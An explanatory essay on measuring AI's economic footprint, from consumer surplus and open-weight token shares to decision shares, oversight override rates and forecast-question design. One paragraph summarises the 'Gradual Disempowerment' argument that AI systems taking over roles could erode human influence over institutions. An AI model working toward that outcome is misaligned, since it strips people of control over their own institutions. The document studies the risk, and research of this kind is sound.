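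Economists use the term "output-saving technical change" for improvements that let people get the same result with fewer purchases. Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to cause a lot of it, for example when a chatbot tells someone that they don't need to see a doctor. Measured output could then fall while people are better off. The problem is worse in public services, because governments often value them at what they cost to provide. If AI halves the cost of processing welfare claims, the accounts may show half as much service.

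New accounting rules will only partly help. The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts treats AI as a separate type of software, so statisticians should eventually be able to track investment in it. But agencies don't yet collect data on the AI services that firms buy, and most surveys record whether a firm uses AI but not how much.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that the tasks current AI could substantially speed up or take over have a labor cost of $1.5 trillion. This figure does not measure missing output or lost wages. SemiAnalysis ranks the evidence for each task on a six-level scale and includes a task in the total if at least one company has said publicly that it uses AI for that work in production. Stronger evidence would be a court case in which a firm successfully defended work done by AI, or an insurer willing to cover the risk of its mistakes. SemiAnalysis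 had found neither, and most of its evidence showed AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

The $1.5 trillion is therefore a pay-weighted exposure figure, much like the Iceberg Index's $1.2 trillion. It depends on companies' statements about themselves, and companies want to appear advanced. To estimate displacement from it, a researcher would have to multiply it by the fraction of the exposed work that people have lost. If that fraction were 2%, displacement would be $30 billion. The figure also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for relatives, and the new work that AI makes worthwhile.

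### AI capital's income and its rental price

*Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), proposes two ways to detect AI's spread in the national accounts. The first is the share of income that goes to owners of AI capital (the software, trained models, data and computing power that firms use to run AI) instead of to workers. The second is how fast the rental price of AI capital falls. This price is the cost of using one unit for a year, whether a firm rents or owns it.

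The two have to be read together. Their relationship depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labor, written σ, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative cost changes. If wages stay the same and the rental price goes from r0 to r1:

change in (AI capital's income / labor's income) = (r1/r0)^(1 − σ)

This has the same form as the spending formula. Suppose AI capital earns $3 for every $60 of wages, and its rental price falls by 90%. It will then earn $0.95 for every $60 of wages if σ is 0.5, and $9.49 if σ is 1.5. If the rental price falls while AI's income share rises, that is a sign that AI is replacing labor across the economy. If both fall, firms may be using much more AI and paying less for it, so a small share doesn't prove that AI does little.

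Bontadini and colleagues estimated substitution between several kinds of capital and labor, using data on nine industries in 12 countries from 1998 to 2019. The elasticities between different inputs ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. They then simulated a 10% annual fall in computing and software prices. These inputs' share of income shrank to zero within 30 years, and labor's share rose. The inputs' share reached zero partly because the method changes each share by a fixed number of percentage points for a given price change. With a constant elasticity below 1, the share would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

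The simulation shows how people can lose most of their income from one market without workers as a whole losing income. Buyers in the 100-unit example save $7,920, which they may spend on other things that people make. The people who sold the 80 units still lose that income. The data also predate modern AI. Bontadini and colleagues warn that if AI takes over tasks that now need human judgment, the elasticities could rise above 1 and labor's share would fall instead.

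Cloud computing makes the income share hard to observe. When an insurer pays $1 million to use a model over the internet, the accounts record a purchased service and credit the income to the AI vendor, so the insurer seems to have no AI capital. The total for the economy is roughly right, but the industry figures make it look as if only technology companies use AI. In US data up to 2024, the income share of digital capital rose mostly in the industries that produce software. When Bontadini and colleagues counted other industries' cloud payments as income from capital, the gap between industries narrowed. This is a rough correction because they couldn't separate AI from ordinary cloud services.

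To measure the rental price, they built an index from the prices of 19 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell by 24.5% a year, but the data are so scattered that the 95% interval runs from a 46% fall to a 6% rise. When they divided each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year. This adjustment assumes that a model with a 10% higher score is worth 10% more, but value may not be proportional to score.

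Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues report a far steeper fall. The price of the cheapest model at the level of the original GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, or about 97% a year. The index follows the leading models, whose makers tend to launch each new version at about the old price, whereas the thousandfold drop is for a fixed level of ability. That makes it the better guide to tasks that an older model could already do, such as drafting a basic will. Average prices on OpenRouter barely changed during 2025 because customers kept moving to better models.

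### Open-weight models' tokens and revenue

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for a larger share of AI use than of AI revenue. Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. Closed models, which only their makers and licensed partners can run, handled close to 80% of the tokens and took in nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on running AI models, and its users are probably more willing than most to switch models.

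More recent figures come from Vercel's gateway, where the share of tokens has grown much faster than the share of money:

| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

The jump in spending in July came almost entirely from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, two Chinese models built for long tasks. These models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Under the formula that links count and value, the average open-weight token earned at most 10% as much as a closed one in June and about 17% in July. Anthropic collected 65% of July's spending with 30% of the tokens.

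*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, includes an undated snapshot in which open-weight models account for 69% of tokens on OpenRouter, up from the 25% that Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in December 2025. The snapshot covers only tokens that could be assigned to a named open or closed model.

If a firm moves a job from a closed model at $1.86 to an open one at $0.23 and uses the same number of tokens, AI does the same amount of work but AI companies lose 88% of the revenue. AI revenue can therefore fall while displacement grows. Stevens estimates that firms spent about $0.03 more on AI for each dollar freelancers lost. If those firms switched to open models at these prices, that figure would drop below half a cent.

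Valuing every token at the same price would raise open-weight models' share of July's spending on Vercel's gateway from 8.6% to 36%, but this overstates their share of the value because customers give harder work to expensive models. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money. If work is valued at what customers would otherwise have paid for it, open-weight models' share probably lies between the two figures. Both figures leave out firms that run open-weight models on their own computers, and Vercel calculates spending from list prices, before discounts.

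### What people gain from free AI

Most users of a free chatbot generate no revenue. Coyle and Poquiz estimate that around 3% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, though the figures they use, 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million weekly users, give nearly 4%. Either way, more than nine in ten users add nothing to household spending in the national accounts, however much they benefit.

Economists can estimate that benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed US users of AI tools in July 2025 and again in March 2026, when they received 1,908 usable answers. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for a month in exchange for one sum, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount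 traces out a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the average multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months, so it depends heavily on a few people who value AI very highly. Multiplying the median instead would give about $16 billion, less than a tenth as much. The average is the right figure for a total, but 12% of respondents refused even $500, and counting them at $500 each accounts for $60 of the $124.50. If they wanted $1,000 each, the total would be $83 billion higher.

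The survey's offers were also hypothetical, and respondents may have turned down $500 more easily because they didn't really have to give up AI. People usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so the $172 billion isn't what AI companies could earn by charging everyone. Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work, and part of what they valued may already show up in their employers' output or their own pay, so adding the estimate to a productivity gain could count the same benefit twice. But a month without AI may be easier to bear than a year, which would make the estimate too low. The rise from 2025 to 2026 is more reliable than either total, because most of these biases should affect both surveys similarly.

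Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues compare the surplus with an estimate of $14.2 billion for AI companies' consumer revenue in 2025. That would be about a twelfth of the surplus, even though the revenue is worldwide and the surplus is for the US alone. The comparison is already dated because AI revenue has grown quickly, but such a gap is normal for new technology. They cite the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only around 3% of the gains from major advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Competitors copy an invention, its price falls, and buyers get most of the benefit. Nordhaus's 3% includes only innovators' returns. Revenue also has to cover costs, so it should be a larger share of the gains.

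Surplus and displacement overlap but are not the same. When AI takes 80 units in the 100-unit example, human sellers lose $8,000, of which buyers save $7,920 and AI sellers get $80. Almost all of the surplus on those units is income that human sellers used to receive. If the low price also brings in 400 new orders, the new buyers benefit and nobody loses a sale. Free chatbots produce both kinds of gain. Someone who plans a trip with one may have stopped paying a travel agent or may never have considered hiring one, and a survey of how much people value the chatbot can't distinguish the two cases. The same is true of the surplus that readers get from AI-made books. To estimate displacement, a survey would have to ask people what they would have bought without the free tool and how much they would have paid.

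## Measuring which decisions pass to AI

When software deletes someone's post or rejects an insurance claim, nobody buys anything, so neither revenue nor consumer surplus captures the decision. For example, if an insurer pays a vendor $0.10 for each claim its AI settles, the vendor earns $95 for settling 950 claims worth $285,000. The vendor would earn the same amount if it charged that fee only to sort the claims into folders.

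A decision share is the fraction of a set of decisions that AI settles. It can show a transfer of control that doesn't appear in payroll and revenue data, but like a task share, it doesn't measure lost pay.

Some researchers want to track which decisions pass to AI because the effects could accumulate. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, customers and officials. If AI takes over those roles a few at a time, people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. AI's share of revenue would give little warning of this.

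### How to build a decision share

The researcher first defines a decision as the point where someone's outcome becomes fixed, such as when an insurer pays or refuses a claim. The claim may involve a fraud check and a damage estimate, and AI may do both while a person sets the payout. The list of decisions should include those to do nothing, such as leaving a post up.

The next step is to record AI's role in each decision:

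- AI recommends, and a person decides.
- AI decides, subject to a person's review.
- AI decides alone.

The last step is to weight each decision by the money at stake or the number of people affected.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims in a month, 950 small ones of $300 each and 50 large ones of $13,300 each. AI settles all the small claims, and staff review 150 of them. AI only suggests a payout on the large claims.

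| AI's role | Claims | Share of claims | Money claimed | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 800 | 80% | $240,000 | 25% |
| Decides subject to review | 150 | 15% | $45,000 | 5% |
| Recommends | 50 | 5% | $665,000 | 70% |

AI settles 95% of the claims and 30% of the money. The insurer could also truthfully say that it uses AI on every claim.

The count share would change little if AI took on a few decisions with much higher stakes. If the insurer let AI settle 20 of the large claims too, AI's share of claims would rise from 95% to 97%, but its share of the money from 30% to 58%.

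Claims should be weighted by the amount claimed rather than the amount paid, because a refused claim pays nothing. If AI refused 190 of the small claims and the researcher weighted by payouts, AI's share would fall from 30% to 26% because of those refusals alone. Weighting by the number of people affected can give a different result. AI's share would be 32% if each large claim came from an apartment building with 40 residents, but 95% if each came from one wealthy homeowner. And $300 may matter more to a poor household than $13,300 does to a rich one, so it makes sense to publish AI's share of the number of claims alongside at least one weighted share.

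### When people review decisions only on paper

A company's records may show that a person makes the final decision, but AI is deciding in practice if that person accepts nearly all of its recommendations after a glance.

The simplest check is the override rate, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. A high rate shows that they are exercising judgment, but a low one is ambiguous. Reviewers override 1% of claims if AI gets 1% wrong and they catch every mistake, but also if AI gets 10% wrong and they catch a tenth of the mistakes.

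A blind test can separate these cases. The company gives reviewers a random sample of claims without AI's recommendation and compares their decisions with AI's. Suppose they disagree with AI on 12% of claims in the blind test but override only 1% when they can see its recommendation. Seeing the recommendation then removes 11 of every 12 disagreements. Crediting AI with that fraction of the large claims would raise its share of the money in the insurance example from 30% to about 94%. That is an upper estimate, because some reviewers will have changed their minds for good reasons.

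An outsider can estimate the average time spent per review without an experiment, using only the number of reviewers and the number of decisions. Two reviewers who each work seven hours a day have 840 minutes between them. If they sign off on 1,680 decisions in a day, each decision gets 30 seconds on average. If reading a file takes five minutes, they can't have read more than a tenth of the files.

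### How much people leave to Claude

Most AI use leaves no log of decisions. For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic instead rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgment, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored highest, because making them requires choosing among many possibilities.

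Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored higher than the chat and Cowork products on 26 of 31 types of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two thirds of that difference came from people handing over more of the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. The median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt, while the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. A detector that examines only the finished posts could label both as AI-written.

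Better models explain only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable model line, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But among conversations that used the smaller Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. So switching products may lead people to delegate more, even if the AI doesn't improve.

Autonomy also rises with computing power, with a correlation of 0.68 between average autonomy and median token use across types of output in chat and Cowork. A rise in tokens per conversation could therefore be an early sign of more delegation, but the correlation compares types of output, so it doesn't show that any particular long conversation left more to Claude.

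The scale measures how much room for choice Claude had, not what was at stake. A game involves hundreds of choices that may affect nobody, whereas an error in a drug-dose calculation, which leaves almost no choice, can kill someone. The scale also doesn't cover what happens after the conversation, when a user who typed one prompt may rewrite the whole post.

### Removed posts and listings in the EU

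Whenever an online platform removes or restricts a user's content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to explain the decision to the user and file the explanation in a public database. As of about September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.8 billion filings from 367 platforms over 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of them, or about 9 million a day, as fully automated. "Automated" includes simple filters as well as AI.

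The number of decisions in these records is a poor guide to their stakes, because a removed listing for a phone case counts as much as a suspended account that someone's business depends on. A third-party summary of the records, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces file most of them, with Google Shopping removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month. At 300 million a month, Google Shopping would account for nearly half of the 3.8 billion. The summary breaks the filings down by platform, category and automation, so a researcher could calculate the automated share for each kind of decision before combining them.

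The database also omits posts that platforms chose not to remove. If software scans a million posts, removes 1,000 and leaves the rest up, the database records 1,000 decisions.

Evidence on overrides comes mainly from the independent bodies that hear users' appeals. They reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with 65% of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods.

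Reversal rates on appeal differ from error rates because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 20 removals and 10 of the appeals succeed, reviewers have reversed half of the appealed decisions but only 1% of all decisions. The 1% is a minimum for the error rate, since some users with good cases never appeal. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that platforms now have to report how many internal appeals they received and whether they upheld or reversed the original decision. Outsiders can therefore calculate this minimum for each platform.

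Account suspensions are among the highest-stakes decisions and are the hardest to check. In the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms don't provide the content an independent reviewer would need, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

### Ad campaigns that run themselves

With Performance Max, a type of Google ad campaign, the advertiser sets goals and supplies material. Google's AI finds the customers, picks the ad and sets the bid, according to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*. Meta's equivalent is Advantage+.

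The research firm Madison and Wall forecast that US advertisers would spend $57 billion on AI-powered campaigns in 2026, up 63% from 2025, according to press coverage cited by Visionary Marketing (2026), a marketing agency. That is about 12% of a $475 billion market, the rest of which was growing by about 5%. These figures imply that AI-powered campaigns made up about 8% of the market in 2025 and account for slightly more than half of the spending added in 2026.

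Shares within Google's ad business are much higher but rest on weaker data. Visionary Marketing's *Performance Max Statistics 2026* (2026) puts Performance Max at 47% of Google Ads spending, up from 31%, based on an audit of 240 client accounts that may not be typical of advertisers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Responds To Comprehensive PMax Report* (2025) cites an earlier third-party report that found Performance Max's share of costs had peaked at just under 82% in May 2024.

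Whether volume and stakes agree depends on which decision the researcher counts. Suppose an advertiser gives a campaign $10,000 and the software buys 20,000 ad placements at $0.50 each. The software makes every placement decision, so it directs all of the money, but a person decides how much to spend. The 12% figure for the whole market is a share of money, and there is no count of placements to compare it with.

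Revenue data would show almost none of this shift. An advertiser who moves $10,000 from a hand-managed Google campaign to Performance Max pays Google the same amount as before, but Google, which sells the ad space, now also chooses what the advertiser buys.

### Purchases by shopping agents

AI's share of online shopping ranges from about 20% to a few hundredths of a percent, depending on which role is counted. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a fraud-prevention company, separates sales that AI influenced, visits through a link from an AI assistant, and orders that an AI agent placed.

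| AI's role in the purchase | AI's share | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced the purchase | About 20% of online sales | Worldwide, 2025 holidays |
| Sent the shopper to the store | At most about 2% of online sales | US, November 2026 |
| Placed the order | About 0.05% of payments | Stripe, Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026 |

The widest measure, from the software company Salesforce, counts spending that AI influenced. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* gives the amount, and the State of AI Report gives the share. Influence can mean anything from a full comparison of laptops to a suggestion for a product the shopper would have found anyway. Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in AI-driven sales for Cyber Week 2026, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). US shoppers spent $48.6 billion online in total from Thanksgiving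 to Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), so the two figures can't cover the same market.

The 2% estimate combines figures from two sources. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a Bain analysis in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Adobe found that revenue per visit on Cyber Monday was 103% higher for visits from AI sources than for other visits, or 2.03 times as high. Putting 1% and 2.03 into the formula that links count to value gives 2%. Here r is above 1, whereas it is below 1 for books and music, probably because many people who click through from an assistant have already decided what they want.

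Agents placed a tiny share of orders, whether measured by number or by dollar value. They placed about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday, or 0.016%, according to Manic (2026), *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the long weekend. The 0.05% in the table is that amount divided by the $40 billion Stripe processed in the same period a year earlier. This year's total was probably higher, which would make the true share a little lower.

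The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. If agents place one order in 6,150, that ratio puts their share of spending at about 0.04%, close to Stripe's figure. Orders above $500 made up 10% of agent orders but at least 30% of the money agents spent. Forter also recorded 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 season, when there were very few.

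The same arithmetic can show that figures are inconsistent. *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that agents accounted for 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value, which would make the average agent order worth about half as much as other orders. But it also puts the average order at about $217 for agents and $98 for people. At those prices, 0.4% of transactions would be 0.9% of the value, so the figures must describe different sets of orders.

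Even "placed by an agent" covers both orders the shopper approves and orders the agent makes on its own. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that shoppers still want the final click, so many agent purchases would be subject to review. OpenAI's new Wallet lets an agent pay on its own within limits the customer sets. The difference matters because agents still make many mistakes. When Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. To tell the two roles apart, payment companies would have to record whether the shopper approved each order and how long the shopper looked at it first.

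## Writing forecast questions about AI's share of a market

AI's share of online shopping is about 20% or a few hundredths of a percent, depending on what AI must do for a purchase to count. Two forecasters who expect the same future could therefore give opposite answers to a question about that share. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting site Metaculus recommends a "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to tell definitively whether the event happened.

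The question "Will AI write most books by 2028?" fails the clairvoyance test. Even a clairvoyant who had read every book would need to know whether a human draft polished by a model counts as written by AI, and whether "by 2028" means by the start or the end of that year.

### A question template

The writer of a question about AI's share of a market has to settle seven things before anyone forecasts:

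| Part | What to decide | Example for books |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Which products compete with one another | Self-published genre novels sold as ebooks on Amazon |
| Unit | What counts as one item | One title, excluding new editions of older books |
| AI threshold | How much AI makes a unit AI-made, and who judges | A named version of a detector flags more than 25% of the full text |
| Weight | What each unit counts for | One each, copies sold, or money spent |
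| Period | When units enter the market and how long to follow them | Released October to December 2027, with sales up to 90 days after release |
| Data source | Whose figure settles the question | A named research team's published estimate |
| Fallback | What happens if the source stops or changes its method | A second named source, or else the question is void |

For books, the hardest part is finding a data source. Chakrabarty and colleagues took their sales figures from a publisher's private panel, which tracks about 95% of the copies sold each day in Amazon's ebook market. Outsiders can't see those figures, so the question writer needs someone with access to commit to publishing the result. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so a question can't ask them to run an AI detector on thousands of novels.

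A 2020 Metaculus question template on US unemployment claims is a useful model for a fallback rule. It named the Bureau of Labor Statistics as its source. If that source became unavailable, a New York Times article could be used instead, and if neither gave a clear answer, the question would resolve as ambiguous. A newspaper is a riskier fallback for questions about AI's market share, because an article might give AI's share of titles when the question is about its share of sales.

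Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes that most ambiguous questions become ambiguous only through unlikely events. Question writers can't anticipate every such event, so the common cases deserve the most care. For example, Kindle Unlimited subscribers borrow novels instead of buying them, so the writer must decide whether a borrow counts as a sale.

### Three questions in place of one

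With the template filled in, the vague question becomes three. All of them cover the self-published genre novels released on Amazon from October 1 to December 31, 2027:

1. Will more than half of the titles have AI text in over 25% of their length?
2. Will those AI-made titles account for more than half of the copies that the whole group sells up to 90 days after release?
3. Will they account for more than half of what buyers spend on those copies, before Amazon's commission?

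The headline also has to change, since a novel that is 30% AI text wasn't written by AI. "Novels with substantial AI text" would match the criteria.

The forecasts for the three questions constrain one another. AI-made novels have so far sold fewer copies per title than other novels, at slightly lower prices. As long as that holds, they can't pass half of revenue before they pass half of copies sold, or half of copies sold before half of titles. A forecaster who gives AI-made novels a 40% chance of passing half of titles and a 60% chance of passing half of revenue must therefore see at least a 20% chance that they will earn more per title than other novels.

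Questions about AI's share of the number of products are also the easiest to manipulate if money is at stake. In a month with 300,000 new ebooks, 60% of them AI-made, someone could raise the share to 61% by uploading about 7,700 more AI-made ebooks. Changing AI's share of revenue takes actual purchases.

### Forecasting the two parts separately

AI's share of value can be calculated from its count share, s, and its relative value per unit, r. Forecasting s and r separately helps because different evidence bears on each. The count share depends on how many people use AI tools and how easily they can publish, while r depends on who those people are and what buyers and platforms do with their work.

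Suppose a forecaster expects 60% of the novels to be AI-made. If each earns half as much as another novel, AI's share of revenue is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 43%. If each earns a tenth as much, it is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or 13%. The last column shows how high r must be for AI to take half the money:

| Count share | Value share at r = 0.5 | Value share at r = 0.1 | r needed for half the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
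| 60% | 43% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 67% | 29% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 0.11 |

A forecast should also include a range. Because the odds of value equal r times the odds of count, uncertainty is simplest to express as a factor. A count share of 60% has odds of 1.5. If those odds could be off by a factor of 2 either way, the count share runs from 43% to 75%. If r is 0.5 and could also be off by a factor of 2, it runs from 0.25 to 1. The two worst cases together give a value share between 16% and 75%, but both errors are unlikely to be that large in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2.7, and the value share runs from 22% to 67%.

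s and r may not be independent. If many hastily written books are published, s rises and r falls, so the errors partly cancel and the range is narrower than if s and r were independent. If established authors take up AI, s and r rise together and the range is wider.

### What changes the relative value

Who uses the tools probably affects r most. Suppose AI-made novels by newcomers earn 0.3 times as much as the average human-made novel, and those by established authors earn 0.7 times as much. If newcomers write 90% of the AI-made novels, r is 0.34. If their share falls to 60%, r rises to 0.46, even though the tools are no better and buyers' tastes haven't changed.

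r can also rise because human-made products earn less. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the revenue lead of novels with no AI text narrowed between the 2023 and 2025 releases as those novels' own earnings fell. A forecaster who attributes the narrowing to better AI novels would expect it to continue as models improve. If crowding caused it, it will continue only as long as the number of books keeps growing faster than spending.

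Platforms can change r overnight by deciding what to recommend, and price cuts lower r when the share is weighted by revenue. AI's share of revenue and its share of units sold can therefore move in opposite directions.

### Telling an early sign from noise

When AI's share of titles jumps, a forecaster can test whether value is following by comparing the growth in AI's odds by title count with the growth in its odds by revenue. Suppose AI's share of titles rises from 20% to 50%, which quadruples its odds, and its share of revenue started at 2%. If r, the ratio of revenue odds to title odds, holds steady, the revenue share should reach about 7.5%. If the revenue share is still 2%, r has fallen by three quarters and the extra titles have not increased AI's share of revenue.

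For novels, output volume looks like an early sign of the value AI captures, because AI's share of sales has risen along with its share of titles. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with light or substantial AI text also held roughly 40% of the top-25 places among the sampled titles, up from near zero in early 2023. For music, the published data don't show whether AI's share of streams rises with its share of uploads. The odds of an upload to Deezer being AI-made grew about 1.5-fold between November 2025 and April 2026, but Deezer's estimate of AI's share of streams, 1 to 3%, is too wide to reveal a similar rise.

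In software, Malo and colleagues separate early indicators, such as what agents can do and how much software people create, from late ones, such as installs and spending. They also set out what would count against each link in the chain:

| Proposed link | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Agents' abilities are growing | The length of task they can complete doubles more slowly |
| People are building more software | No change beyond the earlier trend |
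| Alternatives to paid products are growing faster than software in general | Their share of new projects stays flat |
| People use the alternatives | Use stays negligible |
| Buyers are switching from buying to building | Spending shares and installs don't change |

The third row is a useful check in any market, because a rising number of rivals to one product is weak evidence about that product if everything in the market is multiplying. The second row helps avoid crediting AI with a trend that was already under way. Programmers asked 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, 99.1% below the 2022 level, but the decline had started years before ChatGPT.

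Malo and colleagues caution that a gap between early and late indicators could come before a market shift or could simply persist, so a forecaster should write down a date by which the late indicators should move.

### How resolutions go wrong

In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October the reported figure fell to about $50 billion, although OpenAI hadn't lost any revenue from customers. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the difference comes from how sales through cloud companies are counted. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure restated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's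 method so that investors could compare the companies.

A question on whether OpenAI's annualized revenue would exceed $60 billion by the end of September would have resolved yes based on September's news and no based on October's. The company's ranking against Anthropic, which was at around $65 billion, also depends on the figure used, since OpenAI was ahead at $70 billion and behind at $50 billion. The higher figure is fairer for ranking them because both totals then use the same method, but the lower one is better for measuring value captured because it leaves out money that the cloud providers kept. Counting sales at full price can also double-count spending when adding up a whole market. If a provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale, and the AI company reports $100 in revenue while the provider reports $20, the total is $120 for $100 of spending.

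Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) had described the accounting difference on September 3, so a careful question writer could have specified the method. Extrapolating OpenAI's past growth would also have raised doubts about the $70 billion. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimated that revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year and projected more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) gave the actual figure as $21.4 billion. Nine more months of 3.2-fold annual growth gives about $51 billion, close to the corrected number.

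A forecast question that uses "annualized" revenue also needs to define the term. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) defines it as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. This figure exceeds the past year's revenue whenever a company is growing. A company whose monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year would have annualized revenue of $36 billion but actual revenue of about $24 billion.

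A question's resolution criteria can be precise but not match its headline. The forum discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* reports that many traders lost money on a debt market run by Kalshi, a prediction exchange, and argues that it is very hard to make unambiguous criteria fit a short headline. A question about "AI novels" could have the same problem, because novels with substantial AI text made up about 20% of copies sold in the second quarter of 2026, but nearly 40% if those with light AI text are included.

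Other failures come from the data:

- A pooled share hides a trend. On the question of whether AI-made novels have passed 15% of sales, the pooled figure of 12.1% gives a no and the latest quarter gives a yes.
- A platform changes its rules. Counting tracks on the day they arrive keeps Deezer's planned takedowns of AI tracks from affecting the answer.
- A detector improves. If half of all books are AI-made and a detector catches 80% of them, it reports 40%. If an update raises the catch rate to 95%, it reports 47.5%, enough to cross a 45% threshold without any change in the books.

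The question writer can guard against changes in the detector by naming one version and requiring the source to test it on the same set of human and AI texts at the start and end of the period. Correcting the start and end figures for detector error then makes them comparable.

### Weighting tasks by their value in a fixed year

Some forecasts cover all cognitive work instead of one market. The best-known uses a value weight. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI will need to progress from being able to "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do so for all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines the weight as follows:

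weight of a task = money people earned doing it in 2020 / money people earned in total in 2020

A person's earnings from a task are the time they spent on it multiplied by their hourly pay. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work so that AI could do the task, and could make the changes within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing the task. Since about half of the world's $100 trillion GDP goes to labor, Davidson values automating 20% of tasks at roughly $10 trillion a year.

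A forecast question must weight tasks by what people earned from them in a fixed year, because a task that AI takes over completely has no weight in current earnings. If people earned $20 of every $100 from bookkeeping in 2020, and by 2030 AI does all of the bookkeeping but no other work, AI has automated 20% of the work at 2020 weights and 0% at 2030 weights.

The choice of fixed year also matters. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* suggests that people may already have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. A forecaster using 1700 weights would have seen most of the work disappear while people moved into new jobs. The 2020 weights likewise leave out tasks invented since, such as checking AI output, so AI could reach 100% of 2020's tasks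 while people still earn a living from new ones. Davidson's piece, a summary of a longer report, gives the base year as 2022, but the full report uses 2020. The difference hardly affects a rough model, but it could decide a question with a sharp threshold.

Davidson's measure describes what AI could do, and its deployment may follow a very different timeline. He gave even odds that AI would go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in less than three years, but he expected deployment to take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of tasks if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend.

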